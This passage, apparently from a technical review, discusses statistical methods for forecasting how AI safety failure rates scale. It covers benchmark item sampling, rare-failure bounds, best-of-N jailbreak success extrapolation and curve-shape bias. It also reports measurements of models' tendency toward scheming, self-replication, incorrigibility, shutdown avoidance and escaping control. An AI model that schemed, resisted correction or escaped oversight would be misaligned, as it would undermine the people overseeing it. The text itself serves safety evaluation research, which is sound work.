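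Compare each item with the benchmark as a whole. Suppose that for a model at position $x$ on the size axis, item $j$ has a failure rate $d_j + g_j x$ above the benchmark's average. The number $d_j$ is large for an item that models of all sizes fail unusually often, and $g_j$ is positive for an item whose failure rate falls more slowly with size than the others' (or rises faster). Let $D$ and $G$ be the averages of these numbers over the chosen subset. Every score is then wrong by $D + Gx_i$, and the prediction is wrong by

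$$\sum_i w_i\,(D + G x_i) = D\sum_i w_i + G\sum_i w_i x_i = D + G x^*.$$

The weights add up to one, so the common shift $D$ moves the prediction by $D$, however far away the target is. The error from $G$ grows in proportion to that distance. Testing more models reduces neither error, because neither depends on the number of models.

Suppose the $d_j$ have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the $g_j$ have a standard deviation of 10 points per tenfold increase in size, and the two are unrelated. With 80 shared items, the errors from $D$ and $G$ each have a standard deviation of 2.2 points at the target in the running example, where $x^* = 2$. The combined error has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. For a target another hundred times larger, the standard deviation of the error from $D$ is still 2.2 points, but that of the error from $G$ doubles to 4.5.

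Testing each model on fresh items is not always better than testing every model on the same items. The table compares the two approaches when each of the three tested sizes has the same number of models, and it includes only the error from the choice of items.

| Models tested | Error with the same 80 items for all | Error with 80 fresh items for each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
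| 12 | 3.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 99 | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |

With three models, the weights amplify the independent shifts of fresh subsets, so sharing one subset is slightly better. With twelve or more, these shifts mostly average out, so an evaluator with many models should divide the benchmark into random subsets and give different models different ones. If the prediction concerns only the benchmark, running every item also removes the error. But if the benchmark stands for a wider class of requests, such as everything a user might ask about explosives, even the full benchmark is a shared subset of that class.

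A shared grader causes a similar problem. Safety tests often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits the variance of a benchmark score into components and shows that one of them, a particular judge's leniency or severity towards a particular system, shrinks only with more judges, not with more items. If a judge misses more harm in the fluent answers of larger models, the resulting error has the same form as $Gx^*$.

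### Failures too rare to appear in a short test

As failures become rarer, the evaluator needs more answers per model. The example that led to 80 items had 5 percentage points of scatter around a 20% failure rate, which is 0.31 in log-odds. If the scatter in log-odds stays the same, the best number of items rises to about 230 at a failure rate of 2% and about 720 at 0.2%. Even with 720 items, the evaluator expects only one or two failures per model at the 0.2% rate, and many models will show none.

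A result of zero failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. After 300 answers without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers.

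The bound applies only to the kind of sampling that produced it. Suppose 1% of prompts always lead to harm and the rest never do. A test with 300 different prompts would miss the problem 5% of the time, while a test with ten answers to each of 30 prompts would miss it 74% of the time. The bound also doesn't apply to the larger target model, because zero failures at every tested size are a floor effect and don't show how the failure rate changes with size.

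When a single bad answer is enough to cause harm, the evaluator also has to know how often each prompt fails, which one answer per prompt can't show. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when 10,000 answers were randomly sampled per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27%. Two of the models also switched order after about 1,000 samples, so a test with too few samples can rank models wrongly.

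An automated judge graded these answers, and with so many answers per request, even rare grading mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that received only harmless answers would appear to fail at least once.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They draw answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered version gives a certain harmful answer a thousand times as often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's internals and output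 probabilities, which outside evaluators rarely have. It can measure a safety metric only for a model that already exists.

### Predicting the effect of many attempts

An alternative that needs fewer samples is to take a moderate number and extrapolate to many. The extrapolation depends on how the failure rate varies across prompts as well as on its average. Suppose the average is 1% per attempt. If every prompt has that same rate, about 63% of prompts fail at least once in 100 attempts, but if the average comes from 1% of prompts that always fail and others that never do, only 1% of prompts fail.

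Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate how the failure probabilities are distributed over prompts. (Their term for the event is a "success", which may be a solved problem or a successful attack.) They assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Given its probability, each prompt's number of failures in $b$ attempts is binomial. Combining the two gives the beta-binomial distribution, and they choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. The predicted share of prompts with at least one failure in $k$ attempts is then

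$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right] \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and the approximation holds for large $k$. A small $\alpha$ means that many prompts have probabilities near zero, so the share rises slowly. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 9.9$, the average failure rate is again 1%, but 22% of prompts fail at least once in 100 attempts and 50% do in 10,000.

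The fit uses the raw counts, so a prompt with no failures in 20 attempts counts as weaker evidence than one with none in 2,000. An older method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the observed shares at $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. Kazdan and colleagues point out that these shares all come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and that they differ in precision. The older method sometimes predicted that more than 100% of prompts would fail.

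The tests covered programming problems, mathematics problems and AdvBench, the only one of the three that concerns safety. They used existing collections of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 items. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, or roughly 50 to 100 per item. The beta-binomial predictions were the most accurate across models and datasets.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same distribution to resistance to attack. They estimate $\alpha$ from $n$ attempts per request but start the extrapolation from the share that has actually succeeded by then:

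$$1 - \text{share}_N = (1 - \text{share}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 70% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the formula predicts 88% after 1,000. According to the abstract, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. In simulations with 159 requests, 50 attempts per request were enough to estimate the distribution almost as well as 1,000. The fitted values hold only for the chosen requests, attack, model and judge.

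Both papers assume that attempts are independent, which excludes attackers who learn from each refusal. The beta distribution can also give wrong predictions at very large numbers of attempts, because it implies that every prompt eventually fails. If half the prompts never fail, the true share that fails levels off at 50% while the predicted share keeps rising.

### Spending samples where failures are rare

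Kazdan and colleagues also use a dynamic sampling rule, which always picks the prompt with the fewest failures so far and, among ties, the one with the fewest attempts. If three prompts fail 50%, 5% and 0.1% of the time, seeing one failure from each takes about 2, 20 and 1,000 attempts on average, so the third prompt gets about 98% of the budget. An even split would use two thirds of the budget on the first two prompts, even though both would almost certainly fail within 1,000 attempts.

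For a simpler estimator than the beta-binomial, they derive the best number of attempts for a prompt with failure probability $p$, which is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p\,(1-p)^{2k-1}}.$$

This is largest at $p = 1/(2k)$. For predictions at 1,000 attempts, a prompt that fails 0.05% of the time should get about 29 times as many samples as one that fails 0.5% of the time, and about 14 times as many as one that fails once in a million. The dynamic rule has no such upper limit, so a prompt that never fails would use up the whole remaining budget once the others had each failed, even though its exact probability hardly affects the prediction. A cap on attempts per prompt would prevent this.

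On the real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate the benefit of dynamic sampling from the benefit of the better fit. In simulations, dynamic sampling helped greatly when one prompt failed far less often than the others, and it was never much worse than an even split.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Deployment also brings new prompts, some riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolate the highest values to a larger number of queries.

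Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that for large $n$, $-\ln\left(-\ln Q(n)\right)$ often rises linearly with $\ln n$. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose $Q(n)$ is one in 10,000 for the riskiest query in 100 and one in 1,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a quarter, and extrapolating the line assumes that it shrinks by another quarter each time $n$ grows tenfold. The predicted probability is then about 0.56% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000.

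The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases, and in 86% when going from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that assumes a log-normal distribution. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the log-normal method made them in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

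Most of these forecasts predict the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a proxy for harmful answers in general. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword indicating harm, the forecasts were off by 0.17 on average.

Another test used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and escaping control. In place of the queries, it used up to 100,000 different instructions to the model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no tested instruction had made the model prefer the harmful option, which is when a forecast is most needed, the advantage was smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

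A forecast based on ten queries depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluator did.

The beta-binomial method and the forecasts by Jones and colleagues extrapolate safety metrics to more attempts or queries on the same model, not to larger models. An evaluator could make such a forecast for each tested model and fit a scaling regression to the results. Neither team tested this combination, and the errors would compound. In the running example, with one model at each size, an independent error of one order of magnitude in each forecast would become an error of about 1.5 orders of magnitude at the target size.

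### Why ranking models calls for a different split

Much of the research on dividing an evaluation budget aims to find the best models, not to predict how a larger one will behave. Zouhar and colleagues studied contests between translation systems, in which people rate each output. Their method starts by testing every system on a few items, then allocates ratings in inverse proportion to each system's current rank, so the leader gets twice as many as the second system and ten times as many as the tenth. They prove that this split is the best one, under simplifying assumptions, if the importance of ranking a system correctly is inversely proportional to the square of its rank.

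In simulations with data from 37 past contests, the correlation with the true ranking, weighted towards the top systems, averaged 0.951, compared with 0.924 when every system got the same number of ratings. The simulations covered translation quality and did not include a safety metric or predict results for untested systems.

Testing extra models helps a scaling regression because the regression treats real differences between individual models as noise. It would not help a contest, whose organisers want to measure those differences among the particular systems entered.

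Ranking also requires fewer answers from models whose failure rates are far apart. Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters fail on 50%, 10% and 1.2% of prompts, so that the log-odds of failure fall on a straight line against the logarithm of parameter count. After 400 answers from each model, their order is practically certain, and a contest to rank them could stop sampling. The same line predicts a failure rate of 0.14% for the 1,000-billion-parameter target, but two standard errors either side gives a range of 0.04% to 0.47%, even before allowing for model scatter.

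Each row of the table divides 10,000 answers among the same three models for a different purpose. The row for the worst-case error follows *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), which gives the next sample to whichever quantity has the largest variance per sample so far. That paper uses the rule for judges' scores of individual answers, while the table uses it for the three failure rates.

| Purpose of the split | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | Standard error of the target's log-odds |
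|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the target | 914 | 761 | 8,325 | 0.15 |
| Rank the safest models | 1,818 | 2,727 | 5,455 | 0.17 |
| Equal numbers | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.21 |
| Smallest worst-case error in the three rates | 7,101 | 2,557 | 342 | 0.66 |

The best split for prediction takes answers from each model in proportion to its absolute weight times the standard deviation of one answer in log-odds. The 100-billion-parameter model has the largest weight and the rarest failures, so it gets most of the budget. The ranking split does nearly as well here only because the safest model is also the largest. If all three models failed equally often but the smallest happened to rank first, the ranking split would give twice the variance of the best split for prediction.

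Comparing two systems and predicting a larger model's score can also call for different choices between shared and fresh items. Zouhar and colleagues prove that two systems should answer the same items if each item is equally hard for both, because subtracting one score from the other then cancels the items' difficulty. In a prediction, the weights on the models' scores add up to one instead of zero, so the shared difficulty remains.

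## When the fitted curve has the wrong shape

The design criteria in the running example assume that the log-odds of failure follow a straight line. If they don't, the prediction has bias as well as variance. Variance comes from chance differences between the models and items tested, and it shrinks as the evaluator tests more of them. Bias is the gap between the true value at the target and the value the line would predict after unlimited testing at the same sizes, so more testing at those sizes doesn't reduce it. The mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, but the D-, V-, I- and c-optimal criteria count only the variance.

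### A bend that the tests can miss

Suppose the true curve in the running example has a slight bend:

$$y = a + b\,x + q\,x^2.$$

If the evaluator tests only 1-billion and 100-billion models, $x^2$ equals 1 at both sizes, so the bend raises both averages by $q$ and leaves the slope of the fitted line unchanged. The line predicts $a + 2b + q$ for the target, but the true value is $a + 2b + 4q$. The prediction is therefore off by $3q$, however the evaluator divides the tests between the two sizes. As with any two-size design, the results show no sign of the bend.

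The prediction also misses by at most $3q$ for any other true curve that bends no more sharply than this quadratic anywhere between the smallest tested model and the target. Huang's *Design Problems in Model Robust Regression and Exact D-Optimality* looks for the best extrapolation designs under this kind of limit. The evaluator has to assume the limit holds, because tests on models smaller than the target can't confirm it.

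With four models at each of the three sizes, the fitted line has the intercept $a + 2q/3$ and misses the target by $10q/3$. The models in the middle therefore make the line's prediction slightly worse. Their benefit is that they allow an estimate of the bend,

$$\hat q = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar y_{-1} - 2\bar y_0 + \bar y_{1}\right),$$

where the three terms are the average results at the three sizes. Its standard error is $0.61s$, so the bend reaches two standard errors only when $q$ is about $1.22s$. The line then misses the target by $4.1s$, while the usual formula gives the prediction a standard error of $0.76s$. A bend just large enough to detect thus causes an error more than five times the stated standard error, and the evaluator would still fail to detect it about half the time.

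With $s = 0.5$ and a predicted failure rate of 5%, the stated range is again 2.4% to 10%, but a bend of that size could put the true rate at 29%. Testing 400 models at each size instead of four would make both the stated standard error and the smallest detectable bend ten times smaller, so their ratio would stay the same.

### Bias in the choice of test points

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, studied this problem for predictions inside a region of interest. They assumed that an experimenter fits a line although the truth is quadratic, and they averaged the squared error over the region from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$. For a symmetric design with $n$ tests, a worked version in Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, reduces to

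$$\frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{3c}\right) + q^2\left[\left(c - \frac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \frac{4}{45}\right],$$

where $c$ is the average squared distance of the tests from the centre. The first term is the variance and falls as the tests move apart. The other is the squared bias and is smallest at $c = 1/3$, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.58 from the centre.

Box and Draper found that the best distance rises only to 0.62 when variance and bias contribute equally, and to 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much as bias. Both are well below 1, the distance when all tests are at the ends. They concluded that an experimenter who has to ignore one kind of error might do better to ignore variance. With twelve models, variance and bias contribute equally when $q$ is about $1.3s$, which is close to the smallest bend that the even design can detect.

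The recommendation to move the tests inwards doesn't apply to a target outside the tested range. Moving the two test sizes from $\pm 1$ to $\pm 0.58$ raises the bias at $x = 2$ from $3q$ to about $3.7q$, and also raises the variance. To reduce the bias, the evaluator has to test closer to the target. Testing only 10-billion- and 100-billion-parameter models lowers the bias to $2q$.

*Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) treats the tradeoff more generally. An experimenter can minimise the variance while limiting the worst-case bias, or minimise the worst-case bias while limiting the variance. Wiens proves that both problems lead to the same family of designs, so the experimenter only has to choose how much weight to give to bias. His example fits a line with 40 possible test points, and again predicts only within the tested range. Spreading the tests evenly,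 instead of putting half at each end, raises the average variance by 48% but makes the worst-case squared bias 20 times smaller.

*Robust designs for one-point extrapolation* (Wiens and Xu, 2008) splits the worst-case bias at a single target outside the tested range into two parts. A good design can reduce the part that depends on how far the true curve departs from the fitted one within the tested range, but no design can reduce the other part, which is the departure at the target itself. The paper applies this to accelerated life testing, in which engineers test products under unusual stress and extrapolate to normal conditions.

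Wiens and Xu warn that the Hoel–Levine designs, which minimise extrapolation variance, can have unlimited error once bias is included. The same is true of any design with a finite number of test points, because Wiens and Xu allow departures from the assumed curve to be concentrated at exactly those points. When they limited the size of the departures at individual points, their more spread-out designs still had less bias than the variance-minimising ones, with only a little more variance.

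### Paying to check the shape

The table compares four ways to test twelve models and shows how much precision the evaluator gives up to be able to detect a bend.

| Models at 1, 10 and 100 billion | Variance at the target, line | Bend that reaches two standard errors | Variance at the target, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 9 | $0.33s^2$ | none | cannot be fitted |
| 2, 3, 7 | $0.45s^2$ | $1.41s$ | $4.8s^2$ |
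| 2, 5, 5 | $0.57s^2$ | $1.22s$ | $4.1s^2$ |
| 4, 4, 4 | $0.58s^2$ | $1.22s$ | $4.75s^2$ |

The even split is no better than the split of two, five and five in any column. A design meant only to find a bend, with six models in the middle and three at each end, would still need $q$ to be $1.15s$. With twelve models, the evaluator can therefore hope to find only a pronounced bend.

*Robust optimal extrapolation designs* (1996) puts the loss of efficiency at 40% to 50% when an experimenter designs for a polynomial of too high a degree and the target is far from the tests. In the running example, if the true curve is a line, the best proportions for a quadratic are 57% as efficient as the best ones for a line, a loss of 43%.

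A compromise design loses less efficiency if the assumed curve is wrong. The split of two, three and seven maximises the lower of two efficiencies, one for each curve. It is 75% as efficient as the best design if the line is right and 85% as efficient if the quadratic is right. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (Ai, Dette and colleagues, 2023) lists other compromises, such as maximising the average efficiency, or maximising efficiency for a favoured curve while keeping the others above a minimum. An evaluator can also use a first round of tests to choose the curve and a second to estimate it.

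Ai and colleagues propose a method that runs in many rounds. In each round, the experimenter picks a candidate curve at random, favoring those that have fitted well so far, and runs the best design for that curve. They prove that the combined design becomes as efficient as if the experimenter had known the right curve from the start. However, the proof requires the right curve to be among the candidates and the number of rounds to grow indefinitely. Evaluators who can test only a dozen models are unlikely to get much of this benefit.

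A simpler check is to hold out the largest tested models, fit the curve to the smaller ones and see how well it predicts the held-out results. In the running example, the line through the 1-billion and 10-billion averages misses the 100-billion average by $2q$. This is twice the estimated bend, so the check is equivalent to the curvature test above. The miss at the real target is about one and a half times as large, so the check understates the problem. After the check, the evaluator should put the largest models back into the fit, since leaving them out would raise the miss at the target to $6q$.

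Lourie and colleagues made such a check in their 2026 study of small models. They compared two positions for a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. For each version, they fitted a loss curve to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 134 million. They fitted the curves twice, once letting each version level off at its own loss and once forcing both to level off at the same loss. The two kinds of fit predicted the held-out models about equally well, but they disagreed about larger models. With separate final losses, the version known as post-norm eventually came out ahead, while with a shared final loss its rival, pre-norm, stayed ahead. A successful holdout test at one size can therefore leave open which curve to trust at the next. (The test concerned training loss, not a safety metric.)

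### The cost of a more flexible curve

Even when a bend is suspected, fitting a quadratic can give a worse prediction at the target than a biased straight line, because the quadratic's variance there is much larger. The table gives the typical error at the target (root mean squared error) for twelve models and three sizes of bend.

| Design and fitted curve | No bend | $q = 0.61s$ | $q = 1.22s$ |
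|---|---|---|---|
| 3 small and 9 large, line | $0.6s$ | $1.9s$ | $3.7s$ |
| 4 at each size, line | $0.8s$ | $2.2s$ | $4.2s$ |
| 4 medium and 8 large, line | $0.9s$ | $1.5s$ | $2.6s$ |
| 2 small, 5 medium and 5 large, quadratic | $2.0s$ | $2.0s$ | $2.0s$ |

The quadratic is clearly best for the largest bend and clearly worst when there is no bend. For the moderate bend, a line fitted without the smallest models does better than the quadratic. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues predicted training loss better from a selection of runs than from all of them.

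The evaluator doesn't know which column applies. With four models at each size, a quadratic has a lower mean squared error than a line once $q$ exceeds one standard error of its estimate, which is $0.61s$. Yet a test at two standard errors would fail to detect a bend of that size about five times out of six. An evaluator who keeps the line unless the bend is statistically significant will therefore often keep it when the quadratic would do better.

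The quadratic is an assumption too. Its predictions are unbiased if the true curve is quadratic, but not if the true curve levels off just above the tested sizes. It seems more honest to report the predictions of both curves than to choose one and give only its standard error. Seeing both predicted failure rates, 5% and 29%, is more useful to a developer deciding whether to prepare safeguards than a narrow range around either.

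### How often benchmark scores follow a simple curve

How much effort to put into such checks depends on how often simple curves fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks and found that 18 (39%) scaled predictably. Their data came from Gadre and colleagues' *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), which proposed a scaling law for average performance and left the prediction of individual tasks to future work. Average performance can change smoothly even when scores on many of the individual tasks don't.

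By "predictable", the 2025 paper means that the task score lies close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the model's loss, such as taking its exponential. It gives no numerical threshold for a close fit. The other 28 tasks fall into five groups:

- inverse, where larger models do worse
- nonmonotonic, where the trend changes direction
- noisy, where scores improve but scatter widely
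- trendless
- breakthrough, where scores stay low and then rise quickly

This definition makes the 39% hard to apply to a safety forecast. A breakthrough task follows a sigmoid, so it counts as irregular here, although an evaluator who fits log-odds might describe it well. A task counts as predictable if the curve fits the models in the data, whether or not that curve would have predicted a larger model's performance. The horizontal axis is loss, which the evaluator would also have to predict for a target model that hasn't been trained yet. None of the 46 tasks was chosen as a safety metric.

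A task can also move from one group to another when the experiment changes. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appear in the *DataDecide* collection, where other researchers had trained models on some of the same texts. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in one set of results and followed a clean curve in the other. The two sets differed in model architecture, question format and number of answer choices. BoolQ looked trendless in *DataDecide* but showed a trend in the other set, which covered a wider range of losses. Truong and colleagues also found no useful trend for BoolQ in *DataDecide*, but attributed this to the similarity of its questions. If the narrow range is the real reason, the solution is to test a wider range of models rather than write different questions.

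The choice of text for measuring loss matters too. On HellaSwag, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code, the models trained on C4 appeared much better. On CoQA, switching from C4 to code reversed which collection looked better.

The 2025 paper says that better measurement and fitting might remove some of the irregularity. The 2026 study provides some support for this, because its loss curves became visible only after extensive tuning of the training settings. But it also cites the 39% figure and notes that choosing the metric carefully reduces irregular scaling without eliminating it. The figure is better read as a warning to check each task than as the probability that a given safety metric will follow a simple curve.

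### When larger models do worse, or the trend reverses

Some safety metrics get worse as models grow, but this inverse scaling does not in itself make them harder to predict, since a fitted line can slope either way. Canale's review of earlier work includes a preprint in which sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3% between the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. In another study it covers, the largest models without post-training were the least truthful. In a third, larger models did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

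A U-shaped trend is more dangerous because it changes direction. Suppose models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters fail on 8%, 27% and 38% of prompts, and the underlying curve peaks at 100 billion. A line fitted to the log-odds predicts a 66% failure rate for the 1,000-billion-parameter target, but the true rate is 27%. The bend here is $q = -0.5$. With $s = 0.5$ and four models at each size, a test at two standard errors would miss it nearly two times out of three. If failures instead fell over the tested sizes and then rose, the fitted line would give the evaluator false reassurance.

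If the curve turns only above the largest tested size, the scores will show no sign of it, even with middle models or a holdout test. The evaluator would need some other reason to expect the turn, such as evidence that a larger model could use a harmful strategy that smaller ones cannot carry out.

### Why a sum of power laws steepens

In one common situation, the direction of the error is known in advance. Canale considers the total effort needed to hold a model to a safety target when it comes from several kinds of risk, each of which follows its own power law:

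$$F(N) = \sum_r a_r N^{\alpha_r}, \qquad a_r > 0.$$

The local exponent is the slope of $\ln F$ against $\ln N$ at a given size. Differentiating gives

$$\alpha_{\text{local}} = \sum_r w_r\,\alpha_r, \qquad w_r = \frac{a_r N^{\alpha_r}}{F(N)},$$

so the local exponent is an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each risk's current share of the total. As models grow, the share of each risk changes at the rate $w_r(\alpha_r - \alpha_{\text{local}})$. Risks with above-average exponents gain weight and the others lose it. Differentiating again gives

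$$\frac{d\,\alpha_{\text{local}}}{d\ln N} = \sum_r w_r\,(\alpha_r - \alpha_{\text{local}})^2 \ge 0.$$

This is the variance of the exponents under those weights. It is zero only if all the exponents are equal. Otherwise, the curve keeps steepening until the largest exponent dominates.

Such a curve bends upwards on logarithmic axes, so a straight line fitted to it by least squares must underestimate the value at every size above the tested range. The curve can cross the line at most twice. Least squares makes the deviations from the line add up to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with size, so the curve must lie above the line at both ends of the tested range and below it in between. The gap keeps growing beyond the upper end.

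For example, let $F(n) = n^{0.5} + 0.01\,n^{1.5}$. The second term makes up 1% of the total at $n = 1$, half at $n = 100$ and 91% at $n = 1{,}000$, so the local exponent rises from 0.51 to 1.00 and then 1.41. A power law fitted at $n = 1$, 10 and 100 has an exponent of 0.65 and predicts 82 at $n = 1{,}000$, where the true value is 348. Someone relying on the fit would conclude that the effort grows more slowly than $n$, but above $n = 100$ it grows faster.

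The same argument applies to failure rates that fall with size. Suppose one kind of failure starts at 10% and shrinks as $n^{-0.5}$, while another stays at 1%. The total failure rate is 11%, 4.2% and 2% at the three tested sizes. The fitted power law predicts 0.8% at the next size, but the true rate is 1.3% and can never fall below 1%.

Canale recommends reporting the slope between the two largest sizes next to the overall fit. In the example with rising effort, that slope is 0.76, and extrapolating from it gives 115, which is closer to 348 but still far too low. With four models at each size, its standard error is also twice that of the overall slope. Where the tests can distinguish the kinds of failure, fitting a separate curve to each and adding the predictions avoids the problem, because each kind then follows a simple power law.

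Failures that the tests can't detect make the underestimate worse if they grow at least as fast as the others, because a fit to the detected failures leaves them out. The proposition requires each part to keep its own exponent at every size, and Canale notes that fits to small models can predict too much if some kinds of failure level off or disappear in larger ones. It is also proved only for curves of a certain form, and a real safety metric may not have that form, although some of the slopes in Canale's measurements do rise with size.

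## When safety depends on more than scale

Every scaling regression assumes that the target model differs from the tested models only in scale. If it differs in other ways, even a curve of exactly the right shape can give a wrong prediction. A developer may give the target different post-training, build it on a different architecture, or train it two years later with better methods. The test may also stop measuring the same thing once models are strong enough to recognise it as a test.

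### How far a hidden difference moves the prediction

Let $\delta_i$ be the shift in tested model $i$'s log-odds of failure that comes from anything other than scale, and $\delta^*$ the same shift for the target. With the weights from the running example, the prediction is wrong by

$$\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i - \delta^*.$$

If all the models, including the target, share the same shift, the error is zero because the weights add up to one. If only the target differs, the error is $-\delta^*$ under every design. For example, if new post-training raises the target's log-odds of failure by 1 and the predicted failure rate is 5%, the true rate is 12.5%.

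Differences that correlate with size among the tested models can cause larger errors. Suppose only the 100-billion-parameter models received a newer kind of safety training, which lowers their log-odds by 1. With nine large and three small models, the large models' average has a weight of $3/2$, so the prediction falls by 1.5. If the target gets the same training, its log-odds also fall by 1, but the prediction is 0.5 too low, so a true rate of 5% is predicted as 3.1%. If the target doesn't get the training, a true rate of 5% is predicted as 1.2%. Researchers can't detect this error from the results, because all the large models and none of the small ones had the new training.

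In Canale's reanalysis of the Pythia text classifiers, the exponent of 0.60 for the compute needed to reach the safety target reflects both model size and training schedule. In each round of training, the original researchers attacked a classifier and trained it on the attacked examples. They ran 60 rounds for the smallest model and only 5 for the largest, to spend similar compute on each. For the four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, the exponent is 0.25, with a 95% interval from -0.37 to 0.87. The type of training mattered even more than the schedule. When the researchers trained against a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target, so there was no exponent to estimate.

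### Safety scores that track general capability

Some safety metrics follow general capability closely and others hardly at all. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) gave 24 base models and 22 chat models a capability score, using the first principal component of their results on 14 capability benchmarks. It calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with the sign chosen so that a positive number means more capable models tend to score as safer.

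| Safety benchmark | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Chem (counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe) | -0.88 | -0.86 |
| HarmBench, direct biochemical requests | -0.54 | -0.04 |
| CyberSecEval 2, refusing to help with cyberattacks | -0.25 | 0.55 |
| CyberSecEval 2, "Instruct" test | -0.43 | -0.90 |

Dangerous chemistry knowledge rises with general capability whether or not a model has had chat training, but refusal depends heavily on that training. More capable base models were somewhat more willing to help with cyberattacks, while more capable chat models were less willing, so a regression fitted to base models would predict the wrong direction of change for chat models. Chat training does not always help, as the last row shows. Among chat models, the correlation with general capability was 0.83 for TruthfulQA and -0.73 for resistance to sycophancy.

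Ren and colleagues used these figures to argue that safety researchers should concentrate on benchmarks with low correlations, since greater capability will not solve those problems by itself. Benchmarks with strong correlations in either direction are more promising for forecasting. But even with a correlation of 0.83, the typical prediction error would be 56% of the spread between models if the relation were a straight line. They also studied models that existed by 2024 and didn't test predictions for larger ones. Because the models came from many developers, differences in training could have produced part of each correlation.

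### Risky answers during pretraining

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) later controlled for some of those differences by training their own models. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, they trained 255 models with the same architecture, 85 on each of three text collections, with compute budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs. At each budget, they varied the balance between model size and training data, and used the result at the best balance as a point on the scaling curve.

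They tested the models on 154 sets of questions about AI risk that Anthropic generated with language models, and measured the average probability that a model gave to the risky answer. They sorted the questions into five groups: self-improvement, influence over people, self-replication, scheming, and incorrigibility (resisting correction). Risky answers in the first three groups became more likely as compute increased. The table shows the change for the other two, in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

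| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 0.00 | -0.03 |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | -0.06 | -0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and synthetic text) | +0.02 | -0.39 |

Held and colleagues compared two groups at a time by fitting a power law to the ratio of their losses. If one loss falls as $F^{-\beta_1}$ with compute $F$ and the other as $F^{-\beta_2}$, their ratio changes as $F^{\beta_2 - \beta_1}$, so the sign of the exponent shows whether the gap grows or shrinks. As compute increased, scheming and incorrigibility became less likely relative to self-improvement on all three text collections, while influence and self-replication stayed close to it.

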